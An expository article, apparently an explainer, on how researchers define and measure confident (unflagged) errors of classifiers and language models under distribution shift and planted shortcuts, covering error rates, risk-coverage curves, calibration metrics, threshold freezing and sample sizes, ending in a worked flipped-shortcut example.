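# Measuring confident errors under distribution shift and injected confounding

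## What counts as a confident error, a shift and a confounder

A confident error is a wrong answer that a system gives without any sign of doubt. The system may be an image classifier, a statistical analysis, a chatbot or a software agent. These errors do disproportionate harm because many safeguards send doubtful answers to a person for review, and answers that show no doubt skip that review. Researchers mainly look for confident errors by testing a system on data that differ from the data used to build it, or by planting a misleading pattern in the data and checking whether confidence falls once the pattern stops holding.

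Chest X-rays give a well-studied example. Fluid can collect around a lung, a condition called pleural effusion, and doctors commonly drain it with a tube. The fluid and the tube therefore often appear in the same picture, and a model can score well by detecting the tube. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, point out that such a model is more likely to miss the fluid in patients without a tube, some of whom have not yet been diagnosed or treated.

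Suppose such a patient arrives and the model wrongly predicts "no effusion" with a confidence of 0.97. A confidence is any score or statement of how likely the answer is to be right. The hospital has set a threshold of 0.90. An answer at or above the threshold enters the record without review. Below it, the system abstains and a radiologist reads the image. This wrong answer therefore enters the record as an unflagged error, more commonly called a silent failure. At a confidence of 0.70, the same answer would have gone to the radiologist as a flagged error.

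Raising the threshold to 0.99 would have flagged this patient's case. It would also lower coverage, the share of cases in which the hospital accepts the model's answer, and raise the false-alarm rate, here the share of correct answers that the system flags. A system that flags everything makes no unflagged errors, so a count of confident errors means little without the coverage or the false-alarm rate.

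### The forms confidence takes

The 0.97 above is a class probability, meaning that the model gives each possible label a number and the numbers sum to one. For a yes-or-no question, the raw output is often p, the probability of "yes", so 0.97 confidence in "no effusion" appears as a 0.03 probability of effusion. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, convert p into a confidence by taking the larger of p and 1 − p, which is never less than 0.5. With 120 labels, the winning label can have a far lower probability, so a threshold of 0.6 is much stricter for a 120-label system than for a two-label one. Jones and colleagues use a different scale, half the logarithm of the odds, on which 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5 and a threshold of 1 to about 0.88.

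A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many errors count as confident, or whether any do. *CropCop* (2026), on a model that sorts plants into 120 health classes, reports 82 wrong predictions with a probability above 0.95, 18 above 0.99 and none above 0.999.

A second form of confidence is agreement among repeated answers. Jones and colleagues also run their models ten times on each input with random parts of the network switched off, and define confidence as one divided by the standard deviation of the ten probabilities. This number is not a probability and has no upper limit, so a threshold of 0.90 would be meaningless. The rule for a flag must set the number of repeats and how much disagreement to tolerate. Agreement also fails to reveal consistent mistakes, because a system that makes the same mistake all ten times gets a high score.

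A language model can state its confidence as a percentage or a mark out of ten, but the wording of the request is then part of the measurement. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked three consumer chatbots for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10 on each of 60 Indian contract-law cases, and counted scores of 9 or more as high. Their prompt told the chatbot to act as a senior jurist and demanded a definitive verdict, which they warn may have affected the scores.

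Statistical analyses express confidence in two more forms. A Bayesian analysis starts from prior beliefs, updates them on data and returns a posterior probability, for example 0.98 that a drug lowers blood pressure. An evaluator can apply a threshold to this probability but must name the hypothesis, because the same analysis can give 0.98 that the effect is above zero and 0.40 that it is large enough to matter. A 95% confidence interval is harder to judge because it contains no score to compare with a threshold. It is a range from a procedure that would cover the true value in 95% of repeated studies if the procedure's assumptions held. One workable rule counts an interval as wrong if it misses the true effect, and as flagged if it includes zero and so leaves open whether there is any effect. If the true effect is 10 points, an interval from 2 to 4 is an unflagged error. An interval from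 −1 to 7 is also wrong, but it is flagged, and a careful reader would hold off acting on it.

Finally, an answer can include a warning in words, such as "a small effusion cannot be excluded". Someone has to decide which phrases count as warnings, preferably before seeing which answers were wrong. A disclaimer under every answer would flag every error, but it would also flag every correct answer, giving a false-alarm rate of 100%. Outright refusal is easier to recognise, although Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that most benchmarks discourage it by rewarding guessing over abstaining.

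### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often answers are correct. Of 1,000 answers given with 90% confidence, about 900 should be correct. For disease probabilities, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, define calibration to mean that among cases given a probability p, a fraction p actually have the disease.

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) stress in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* that good calibration does not rule out unflagged errors. For example, a model that gives each of its 1,000 answers a confidence of 95% and gets 950 right is perfectly calibrated, but a confidence threshold of 90% would flag none of its 50 errors.

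Calibration also does not carry over from one population to another. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, study a related problem, collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and the drain that treats it, and use a standard formula to adjust a score for a change in disease frequency. Suppose three-quarters of the training patients with a drain had a collapsed lung, and the model's scores were accurate for them. In a population where only half of such patients have the disease, a score of 0.90 should drop to 0.75. Similarly, if a quarter of the training patients without a drain had the disease and half do in the new population, 0.90 confidence that the lung is healthy should drop to 0.75. The model still gives 0.90 in both groups, so a quarter of those answers are wrong instead of a tenth.

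### Covariate shift and concept shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was built on and the data it is used on. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. For example, a new scanner may produce blurrier images, or a clinic may see older patients, but an image that shows fluid around the lung should still be labelled that way. Bungert and colleagues sort medical shifts by their source: image corruption, new sites with other scanners and protocols, and unfamiliar variants of a disease.

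In a concept shift, the relation between the input and the correct output changes. The 2018 amendment to India's Specific Relief Act, one of the subjects John and colleagues tested, is an example. Before it, judges had discretion over whether to order a party to carry out a broken contract. The amendment made such orders the default, with exceptions. The same facts can now call for a different verdict, and nothing in the facts shows that the law has changed, whereas blur in an image is visible.

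*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) instead distinguishes shifts that preserve the label from shifts that introduce a new class. In its example of a new class, a classifier for apes and bears receives a picture of a house number. Neither label is correct, so abstaining is the only good response.

The chest-tube case can involve either covariate shift or concept shift. If every image showed clearly whether fluid was present, a clinic full of untreated patients would only change the mix of images, which is a covariate shift. But some images are ambiguous, and for those the tube is real evidence. Among hazy images without a tube, fluid is more common in the new clinic than it was in training, so the relation between input and right answer has changed, which is a concept shift.

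### Confounders and shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in training only through a correlation that can break. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate without either causing the other. Many machine-learning papers call shortcuts "confounders", but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, recommends keeping the word for its causal meaning.

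The survey's example is a model that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. A bird's characteristics, meaning its appearance and abilities, affect both the habitat in the background of the photograph and the label. The background and the label don't directly affect each other, but they are correlated because traits such as webbed feet suit a bird to life on water and also lead people to class it as a waterbird. The characteristics are the confounder, and the background is the shortcut. A model that relies on the background misclassifies a landbird photographed in front of a lake.

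By this standard, the chest tube is a shortcut without a confounder. Its diagram is a chain in which fluid leads to a doctor's decision, which leads to a tube. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), which examined drains in images of collapsed lungs, treats the drain as a variable of the healthcare process. A pacemaker would fit the strict definition better, because heart disease can cause both fluid around the lung and the need for a pacemaker. The device would then predict the fluid even though neither causes the other.

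The difference matters most when the aim is to estimate an effect. A model that only predicts can use a shortcut without harm while the correlation holds. But if sicker patients get a drug more often and also die more often, the estimate of the drug's effect is wrong even on the data that produced it.

Evaluators inject confounding because in ordinary data nobody knows exactly how strong it is or, in causal questions, what the true effect is. They do this by planting a mark in the inputs, choosing which cases to include, or simulating the data. Jones and colleagues chose training images so that the label for a support device, such as a chest tube, matched the label for fluid in 90% of them. Of the 112,100 images, 5,467 had fluid but no device. Kina and Petersen set the match between drains and disease at 75%, then tested on equal numbers of all four combinations of the two. Choosing images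 doesn't change the diagnosis attached to each one, so the evaluator still knows which answers count as right and can raise the correlation step by step to see when unflagged errors appear. Planting marks and choosing cases usually create a shortcut rather than a common cause in the strict sense. A simulation can include a true common cause, in which case the evaluator also specifies the true effect.

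A confounder's strength is known only as accurately as the labels it is based on. Kina and Petersen had to get most of their drain labels from a second classifier, keeping only its most confident outputs. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images automatically labelled "no drain" and found a drain in three of them. A planted fault also tests only for faults of the same kind. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) made software agents fail silently by withholding particular tools, so every failure was certain by construction. But its detector checks for the use of exactly those tools, and the paper limits its claim to such faults.

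### Names that cover several quantities

The literature has no settled vocabulary for confident errors, shifts or confounders. For example, Bungert and colleagues define a silent failure as one wrong prediction with a high confidence score. Jaeger and colleagues define the rate of silent failures as the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible thresholds. In *When Shallow Wins*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a silent failure rate of 8.8%, or 44 of the 500 answers to a set of mathematics problems. They count an answer as confident if the model's internal activity was similar across two runs. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) doesn't require a confidence score and uses the term for a component that fails while reporting that it is working.

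The term "high-confidence error" is also ambiguous. John and colleagues describe their High-Confidence Error Rate in the abstract as a percentage of incorrect verdicts, but their formula divides by all cases. The formula therefore gives the confident-error rate, the share of all cases that are both wrong and unflagged. Meta AI got 19 of 60 cases wrong, all with a mark of 9 or 10, so its confident-error rate was 31.7%, but its unflagged share, the share of errors that are unflagged, was 100%. Liu and colleagues report the unflagged share with a threshold of 0.9. Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) also report it in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, with the threshold set so that the false-alarm rate is 20%.

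A third option is the accepted-error rate, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. *CAMEL* (2026) reports it as high-confidence error. In a question-sorting test in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026), one model made 13 errors among 169 accepted answers at a threshold of 0.8, and another made 65 among 127. The paper cautions that this rate is not a fraction of all examples.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, defines "hallucination rate" differently, as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 5 wrong and declines 5, while another gets 40 right, gets 6 wrong and declines 54. The first has a hallucination rate of 50% and the second 10%, although the second gave more wrong answers.

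## How confident errors are counted and summarised

The three rates introduced above can be written as probabilities. The confident-error rate, P(wrong and accepted), is the chance that the next case ends in a silent failure. The accepted-error rate, P(wrong given accepted), is the chance that an accepted result is wrong, which is what a doctor needs to know on finding an unreviewed result in a patient's record. The unflagged share, P(accepted given wrong), is the fraction of errors that are accepted without a warning.

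### Three rates and one identity

Other papers from 2026 use other names for these rates. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, divide confident errors by all cases and call the result the Unsafe Confident Error Rate. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, do the same with a threshold of 0.8 and call it the False Trust rate. Despite its similar name, the "Confident-Wrong-Answer Rate" in *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) divides by the accepted answers. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, divide by the errors and use the term silent failures. The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is related to the unflagged share, and would equal it if the model would have answered every declined question incorrectly.

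An identity ties the rates together:

confident-error rate = coverage × accepted-error rate = error rate × unflagged share

The share of accepted answers that are wrong and the share of wrong answers that are accepted have the same numerator, which is the number of answers that are both wrong and accepted. The definition of conditional probability therefore relates the two shares.

Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 cases from a shifted population.

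| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 400 | 200 |
| Unflagged errors | 120 | 100 |
| Accepted answers | 400 | 850 |
| Confident-error rate | 12% | 10% |
| Accepted-error rate | 30% | 11.8% |
| Unflagged share | 30% | 50% |

For A, both products in the identity are 40% × 30% = 12%, because A happens to have as many errors as accepted answers. For B, they are 85% × 11.8% = 10% and 20% × 50% = 10%. B has lower confident-error and accepted-error rates than A, but a higher unflagged share. A paper that reported only the unflagged share would make A look safer, although B lets fewer errors through and answers more than twice as many cases without help.

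The identity also converts one paper's measure into another's. Siddiq and colleagues tested whether programs written by language models were secure. At the least random setting, 14.5% of GPT-4o-mini's programs passed, so 85.5% were errors. The False Trust rate was 33.5% when the model stated its confidence as a number, and 85.0% when the researchers computed confidence from the probabilities of the words in the program. Dividing these rates by 85.5% gives the share of errors that went unflagged, which was 39% for stated confidence and 99% for computed confidence. Computed confidence therefore flagged almost none of the errors.

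Dividing the confident-error rate by the overall error rate can also reveal inconsistent figures. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues report an accuracy of 51.7%, confident errors in 38.4% of all cases, and high confidence in 72% of errors. With an error rate of 48.3%, the share of errors made with high confidence should be about 80%, so the 72% must come from a different set of cases or a different calculation.

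All of this assumes that the evaluator can see the answers the system withheld, but often the system returns only "I don't know". Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat those withheld answers as missing data. If System A declined its 600 unaccepted cases without showing its answers, an evaluator could still compute its confident-error rate and accepted-error rate. But the total number of errors could be anywhere from 120 to 720, so the unflagged share could be anywhere from 17% to 100%. The best remedy is to make the system answer every case during the test and apply the threshold afterwards. Where that is impossible, Choe and colleagues show that an evaluator can still estimate the accuracy the system would have had without abstaining, provided the test data are independent of the training data and the system has some chance of answering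 every kind of input. If it always declines a certain kind, its hidden answers there could have any error rate, and no statistical method can recover it.

### False alarms

A system that flags everything accepts no answers, so its accepted-error rate is zero divided by zero. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) correctly reports this rate as undefined, not zero, because a zero would put a system that answers nothing at the top of the ranking. Such a system can be identified by its false-alarm rate, which is 100%.

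The false-alarm rate also changes how Systems A and B compare. A gets 600 cases right and flags 320 of them, a false-alarm rate of 53%. B gets 800 right and flags 50, a rate of 6%. Suppose the operator of B also sent a random half of its accepted answers for review. That would leave 50 of B's 200 errors unflagged, or 25%, and raise its false-alarm rate to 53%. B would then flag a larger share of its errors than A at the same false-alarm rate. A's lower unflagged share in the original comparison therefore comes from flagging more answers, not from better confidence scores.

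The error rate, the unflagged share and the false-alarm rate are enough to calculate all the other figures. This is particularly useful under distribution shift, where confident errors can increase because the system makes more errors or because it flags a smaller share of them. Suppose a system has an unflagged share of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and a shift raises its error rate from 5% to 40% but changes nothing else. Its confident-error rate rises from 1.5% to 12%, and its accepted-error rate from 1.7% to 18%. The system still flags the same share of its errors, but it makes eight times as many. The confident-error rate alone wouldn't show whether the error rate, the unflagged share or both had risen.

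Some tests can't detect unnecessary abstention because abstaining is always the correct answer. In one experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues took multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Any other choice counts as an error. A model that picked the new option every time would score perfectly, so the result means little without a matching test on intact questions that also include this option. Their other experiment kept the correct option but did not add the abstention option, so it can't serve as that test.

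The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm they do compared with missed problems. Siddiq and colleagues argue that in software security a missed vulnerability can lead to a data breach, whereas a false alarm takes only some review time. That is fair for a single alarm, but with thousands of them review becomes the bottleneck, and a reviewer who has dismissed fifty in a row may not check the next one carefully.

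### Curves over all thresholds

A comparison of two systems may favour one at a confidence threshold of 0.90 and the other at 0.95. The risk-coverage curve shows the results at every threshold. To draw it, an evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, accepts the top one, then the top two and so on, and plots the accepted-error rate at each step against coverage.

Gogulapati draws such curves for an image classifier that gets 708 of 10,000 photographs wrong. One of the confidence scores is entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the ten possible labels. Among the 5,000 answers with the lowest entropy, 8 are wrong, an accepted-error rate of 0.16%. The rate rises to 0.61% at 70% coverage, 3.12% at 90% and 7.08% at 100%.

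The area under this curve, or AURC, is the average accepted-error rate over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. It is the same quantity as Jaeger and colleagues' averaged rate of silent failures. An error in first place in the ranking weighs heavily because it counts as one wrong out of one, then one out of two, and so on down the list. Among 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to the AURC as one in 500th place.

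In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) consider this weight excessive and propose plotting the confident-error rate instead, which they call generalised risk. Gogulapati's classifier has 8 confident errors in 10,000 cases (0.08%) at 50% coverage and 281 (2.81%) at 90%. The area under this curve is the AUGRC, the confident-error rate averaged over all levels of coverage. In the AUGRC, an error on the most confident prediction counts only about twice as much as one in the middle of the ranking.

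The two areas can rank two systems differently. For example, systems C and D each give ten answers and get two wrong. C's errors are in first and last place, and D's are in fourth and sixth.

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.11 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. C has a slightly higher AUROC but a much worse AURC. Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on real photographs, where a method with lower accuracy and a poorer ranking got the better AURC. A handful of very confident errors caused the reversal, and many of the images involved were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Because AURC depends so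 heavily on a few confident errors, it is sensitive to labelling mistakes. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

AURC's ranking is still right at some thresholds. D has no errors among its three most confident answers and C has one, so an operator who would accept only those three should prefer D. An operator who would accept six should prefer C. Averaging over all thresholds hides this difference, so AURC can't replace the rates at the threshold someone will use. Traub and colleagues themselves suggest restricting the area to the range of coverage that matters.

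#### Where the AUGRC formula comes from

AUGRC depends on only two things, the accuracy (acc) and the AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

Traub and colleagues derive this with integrals, but a shorter argument gives the same result. Averaging over all levels of coverage is the same as picking a case at random and using its confidence as the threshold. AUGRC is therefore the chance that one random case is wrong and has a higher confidence than a second random case. There are two ways for this to happen:

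- The second case is right. The chance of drawing a wrong case and then a right one is (1 − acc) × acc, and the wrong one ranks higher with probability 1 − AUROC.
- The second case is also wrong. The chance of drawing two wrong cases is (1 − acc)², and by symmetry the one drawn first ranks higher half the time.

Adding the two gives the formula. With random confidence scores, AUROC is ½ and the formula reduces to ½ (1 − acc). At 50% coverage, for instance, a random choice accepts half of the errors. With a perfect ranking, AUROC is 1 and the formula reduces to ½ (1 − acc)². This term remains because the average includes very high coverage, where all the correct answers have already been accepted and only errors are left. For a system with 80% accuracy, random scores give 10% and a perfect ranking gives 2%. The highest possible value is ½, for a system that is always wrong.

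For Gogulapati's classifier, the formula gives an AUGRC of 0.76% for entropy, compared with 0.25% for a perfect ranking and 3.54% for a random one. A score based on how far an image is from typical members of its predicted class does worse, at 1.42%.

Two confidence scores from the same predictor share the same accuracy, so AUGRC must rank them the same way AUROC does. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on rare diseases, confirmed the formula linking the two metrics to within 0.00001 on its own results, and therefore did not present AUGRC as independent evidence. In one of its tests, one score did better over the whole curve and the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at the chosen operating point, but the data were inconclusive about which score was better.

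#### Conventions that change the number

AURC can be calculated in different ways, so two papers can report different values for the same data. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) starts its curve at a coverage of one answer instead of zero and divides the area by the width of the curve's range, which gives slightly larger values. According to the same paper, a curve drawn from the pooled results of several trained models can also differ appreciably from the average of their separate curves.

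Ties in confidence are a bigger problem for language models, which tend to give many answers the same round number. If forty answers share a confidence of 95, the curve depends on the order in which they are listed. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, averages over all possible orders within a tie and shows that a seemingly harmless choice in how to sum the area can change which of two systems scores better.

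Comparing systems on these summaries also requires many labels. To compare two systems on accuracy, an evaluator needs correct labels only for the cases on which they disagree. AUGRC requires more, because two systems can make the same mistake with different confidence. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, Kuboyama found that labels for the disagreements settled every choice by accuracy and none by AUGRC. Even with hindsight about which labels would be most useful, settling the winner by AUGRC took 56 to 57% of the labels on average.

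### Calibration error and the Brier score

Many papers report neither the rates nor the curves and give a calibration error instead. The usual one, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten or fifteen of equal width. In each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

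ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

ECE uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. Siddiq and colleagues therefore also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident system.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

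Brier score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (p − y)²

A wrong answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.9025 to the sum, and a right one adds 0.0025. A multiclass version adds up the squared distances for every possible label and produces different numbers, so a paper should state which version it uses.

The constant system in the table below is the calibrated system from the earlier example. It gives 95% confidence to all 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right. The two-level system is also calibrated and equally accurate. It gives 99% confidence to 900 answers, of which 891 are right, and 59% confidence to the other 100, of which 59 are right. The threshold for a confident error is 90%.

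| | Constant system | Two-level system |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| AUGRC | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Confident-error rate | 5% | 0.9% |
| Unflagged share | 100% | 18% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 6.2% |

Both systems have a perfect ECE, yet one lets all 50 errors through and the other lets 9 through. A system can also have a terrible ECE and still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If it gave every right answer a confidence of 65% and every wrong one 55%, its ECE at this accuracy would be 0.36, but a threshold of 60% would catch every error with no false alarms.

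Real systems show the same gap. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares two confidence signals from one model on clean images, where the model is right 99% of the time. The signals look the same on a plot of accuracy against confidence, but their AUROCs are 0.49 and 0.92, so the first is no better than chance at picking out errors. In Gogulapati's experiment, adding a third signal to a combined confidence score improved the ECE from 0.026 to 0.019 but worsened the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88.

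A confidence score can have a near-zero ECE by construction. Siddiq and colleagues had each model attempt each programming task 20 times and used the share of the 20 programs that were secure as the confidence for each one. Those shares match the outcomes almost perfectly because they are calculated from those outcomes. But a secure and an insecure program for the same task get the same score, so a developer can't use it to decide which one to reject.

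The Brier score distinguishes the constant system from the two-level one because it rewards confidence that varies with correctness. Traub and colleagues object that it mixes ranking with calibration, so a system can improve its ranking and still get a worse score. The Brier score also requires a probability, so it can't be applied directly to measures such as the disagreement among repeated answers.

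### Measures aimed at confident errors

Because most answers are usually right, they dominate both ECE and the Brier score. Several recent proposals concentrate on the errors. The most developed is the calibrated size ratio, or CSR, which Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, define as

CSR = (1 ÷ n) × Σ over wrong answers of 1 ÷ (1 − confidence)

A calibrated system makes, on average, one error in every 100 answers that it gives with 99% confidence. An error at 99% confidence therefore counts as 100 answers, and an error at 95% counts as 20. CSR is the sum of these counts over all observed errors, divided by the actual number of answers. For a calibrated system it should be close to 1. A CSR of 10 means that a calibrated system would have needed ten times as many answers to make errors like these.

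Each of the constant system's 50 errors accounts for 20 answers, which makes 1,000 in total and a CSR of exactly 1. If one of those errors had a confidence of 99.99% instead of 95%, it would account for 10,000 answers by itself. The CSR would jump to about 11, while the ECE would rise from 0 to 0.00005. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove more generally that, for any dataset with at least one error, confidence scores can be chosen to make the ECE smaller than 1/n and the CSR as large as one likes.

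Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method that replaces the raw scores with a step function fitted to labelled examples, pushed the CSR more than one standard deviation above 1 on 11 of 15 datasets. The CSR was that high on 6 datasets with the raw scores and on 3 with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve. If the highest step in isotonic regression happens to contain only right answers during fitting, the method assigns it a confidence of exactly 100%, and a later error at that level is catastrophic.

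CSR is undefined when an answer has 100% confidence, so evaluators have to cap the scores, and one mislabelled case near the cap can decide the result. CSR also doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, since the constant and two-level systems both have a CSR of 1. To measure this, Martin-Maroto and colleagues add confidence-weighted accuracy, the share of all confidence that goes to right answers, which is 95% for the constant system and 96.5% for the two-level one. They also convert the CSR into a "risk probability", which is one minus a p-value. It shows how surprising the errors would be if the system were calibrated, not the probability that the system is overconfident.

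*Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026), on detecting faults in computer logs, proposes a simpler measure, the average confidence of the wrong answers. In its tests, this average often exceeded 0.9 even when ECE and the Brier score looked moderate. It is 0.95 for the constant system and 0.66 for the two-level one, so it distinguishes them. Like the unflagged share, however, it does not reflect how many errors there are, and a system can lower it by giving every answer low confidence. It therefore needs to be reported with the error rate and the false-alarm rate.

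### Freezing the threshold

In a test under distribution shift, the evaluator should choose the threshold on unshifted data and keep it fixed. Suppose a hospital sets a threshold of 0.90 on its own patients and then opens a new clinic. It doesn't yet know the right answers for the new patients, so it has no basis for choosing a better threshold. An evaluator who has those answers could raise the threshold to 0.97 and report that the accepted-error rate is back to normal. But that result wouldn't reflect how the system would have performed when the clinic opened, because the hospital couldn't have known to choose 0.97.

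Thresholds for ordinary test data should also be fixed before testing. *CropCop* chose thresholds on a separate validation set, aiming to accept 80%, 90%, 95% and 98% of answers, and applied them once to the test set. Gogulapati went further and fixed a list of 21 candidate thresholds for each confidence score before looking at any of the labels used to choose among them.

Reporting results at 80% coverage on shifted data changes the confidence threshold, which can hide the effect of the shift. If blurry images lower every confidence score by 0.15, the answers stay in the same order, so the errors among the top 80% don't change, and neither do the AUROC, AURC and AUGRC. But at the frozen threshold of 0.90, every answer now goes to a radiologist, because an answer would have needed an original score of at least 1.05 to pass. A shift that raised every score would also leave these measures unchanged,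 but it would be far more dangerous because errors that used to score below 0.90 could pass. Areas under curves measure how well confidence ranks the answers, so only the rates at the frozen threshold, reported with the new coverage, show what would have happened to the patients.

A hospital can legitimately adjust its threshold to keep coverage at 80%, since that requires only a batch of new cases without the right answers. It is then testing a different procedure, and the report should describe it as such.

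Some methods choose the threshold to guarantee a limit on errors. *Pause and Reflect* (2026), which studies language models that vote among several chains of reasoning, sets the threshold on labelled examples so that the confident-error rate on the next example stays below a chosen level on average. The proof requires the old and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities. A distribution shift generally breaks that assumption. Gogulapati's guarantee on the accepted-error rate has the same limitation, and he warns that the name ShiftGuard is not evidence of protection against shift, since he tested no shifted data.

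### How many cases a test needs

Because no guarantee carries over to the shifted population, the evaluator has to count errors on labelled cases from it, and confident errors can be rare enough for a small test to miss them. Suppose a test finds no errors among 300 accepted answers. If the true accepted-error rate were 1%, the chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 1%. When no errors are found, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of accepted answers. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 accepted answers without an error.

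When there are some errors, the Clopper-Pearson method gives an exact upper limit on the error rate. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes that limit too low, so Gogulapati divides the permitted 5% chance of being wrong among all 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size he considered. With that correction, no errors in 300 accepted answers would give an upper limit of nearly 3% instead of 1%. In his own data, 15 errors among 846 accepted answers (1.8%) gave an upper limit of 4.0%. With 1,000 labelled images, he could guarantee an error rate below 5% among accepted answers while accepting 85% of the test images, but with 250 he could accept only 71%.

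The unflagged share is even less certain because it is calculated from the errors alone. All 19 of Meta AI's wrong verdicts in John and colleagues' study came with high confidence marks, but 19 out of 19 is compatible with a true share as low as 85%. System B's lower confident-error rate in the table could also be due to chance. With 1,000 separate cases for each system, the difference between A's 12% and B's 10% has a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. The difference in unflagged shares is far too large to be due to chance. Running both systems on the same cases and comparing them case by case usually narrows the interval.

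These calculations assume that every case is independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. Siddiq and colleagues report a False Trust rate of 33.9% for GPT-4o-mini, with an interval from 31.8% to 35.9%. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the results and recording how much the rate varies. The interval is about as wide as 2,000 independent answers would produce. But the 2,000 answers at each setting are 20 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to fail together. If all 20 attempts at a task always had the same outcome, there would be only 100 independent results, and the margin would be about 9 points on either side instead of 2. Resampling whole tasks instead of single answers would account for this.

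A larger sample doesn't help when it is unclear which answers are wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) counts the wrong answers given with a stated confidence above 80 out of 100, excluding 14 wrong answers that had no stated confidence. The share above 80 fell to about 50% under a provisional second scoring, which accepted some answers that the original scoring had marked wrong. The paper advises against quoting the share from either scoring without naming the scoring and the population.

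## What theory says confidence can reveal when a causal relation changes

A model computes its confidence from the input alone. Unless the model is retrained, the same chest X-ray gets the same score in every hospital, whether or not the patient has fluid around the lung. If a concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, the scores stay the same too, so no threshold on them can flag the new errors.

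### Two examples of a flipped shortcut

Experimenters can plant a shortcut in real images and then reverse how it relates to the label, but a made-up case makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose a model has to predict a yes-or-no label from a single feature, a shortcut that matches the label in 90% of training cases. Both labels are equally common. The model does best by giving the answer that matches the shortcut with 90% confidence, which makes it perfectly calibrated on those cases.

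After the shift, the shortcut matches the label in only 10% of cases. Its two values are still equally common, so the distribution of inputs is unchanged. Confidence stays at 90% on every case while accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. At a threshold of 0.90, the confident-error rate rises from 10% to 90%.

Most real models also have some evidence that stays reliable after the flip, so the second example adds a stable feature that matches the label in 75% of cases both before and after it. Among cases with the same label, the two features are independent, so the model can multiply their odds. The shortcut gives odds of 9 to 1 for the label it points to, and the stable feature gives 3 to 1.

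- When the features agree, the odds are 9 × 3 = 27 to 1, a confidence of 27/28 or 96.4%.
- When they conflict, the odds are 9 ÷ 3 = 3 to 1 in favour of the shortcut, a confidence of 75%.

The model therefore always answers with the shortcut, and the stable feature only raises or lowers its confidence. In training, both features are right in 90% × 75% = 67.5% of cases and both are wrong in 10% × 25% = 2.5%, so they agree in 70%. After the flip, both are right in 10% × 75% = 7.5% and both are wrong in 90% × 25% = 22.5%, so they agree in 30%.

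| | Confidence | Share of training cases | Accuracy in training | Share of cases after the flip | Accuracy after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features agree | 96.4% | 70% | 96.4% | 30% | 25% |
| Features conflict | 75% | 30% | 75% | 70% | 3.6% |

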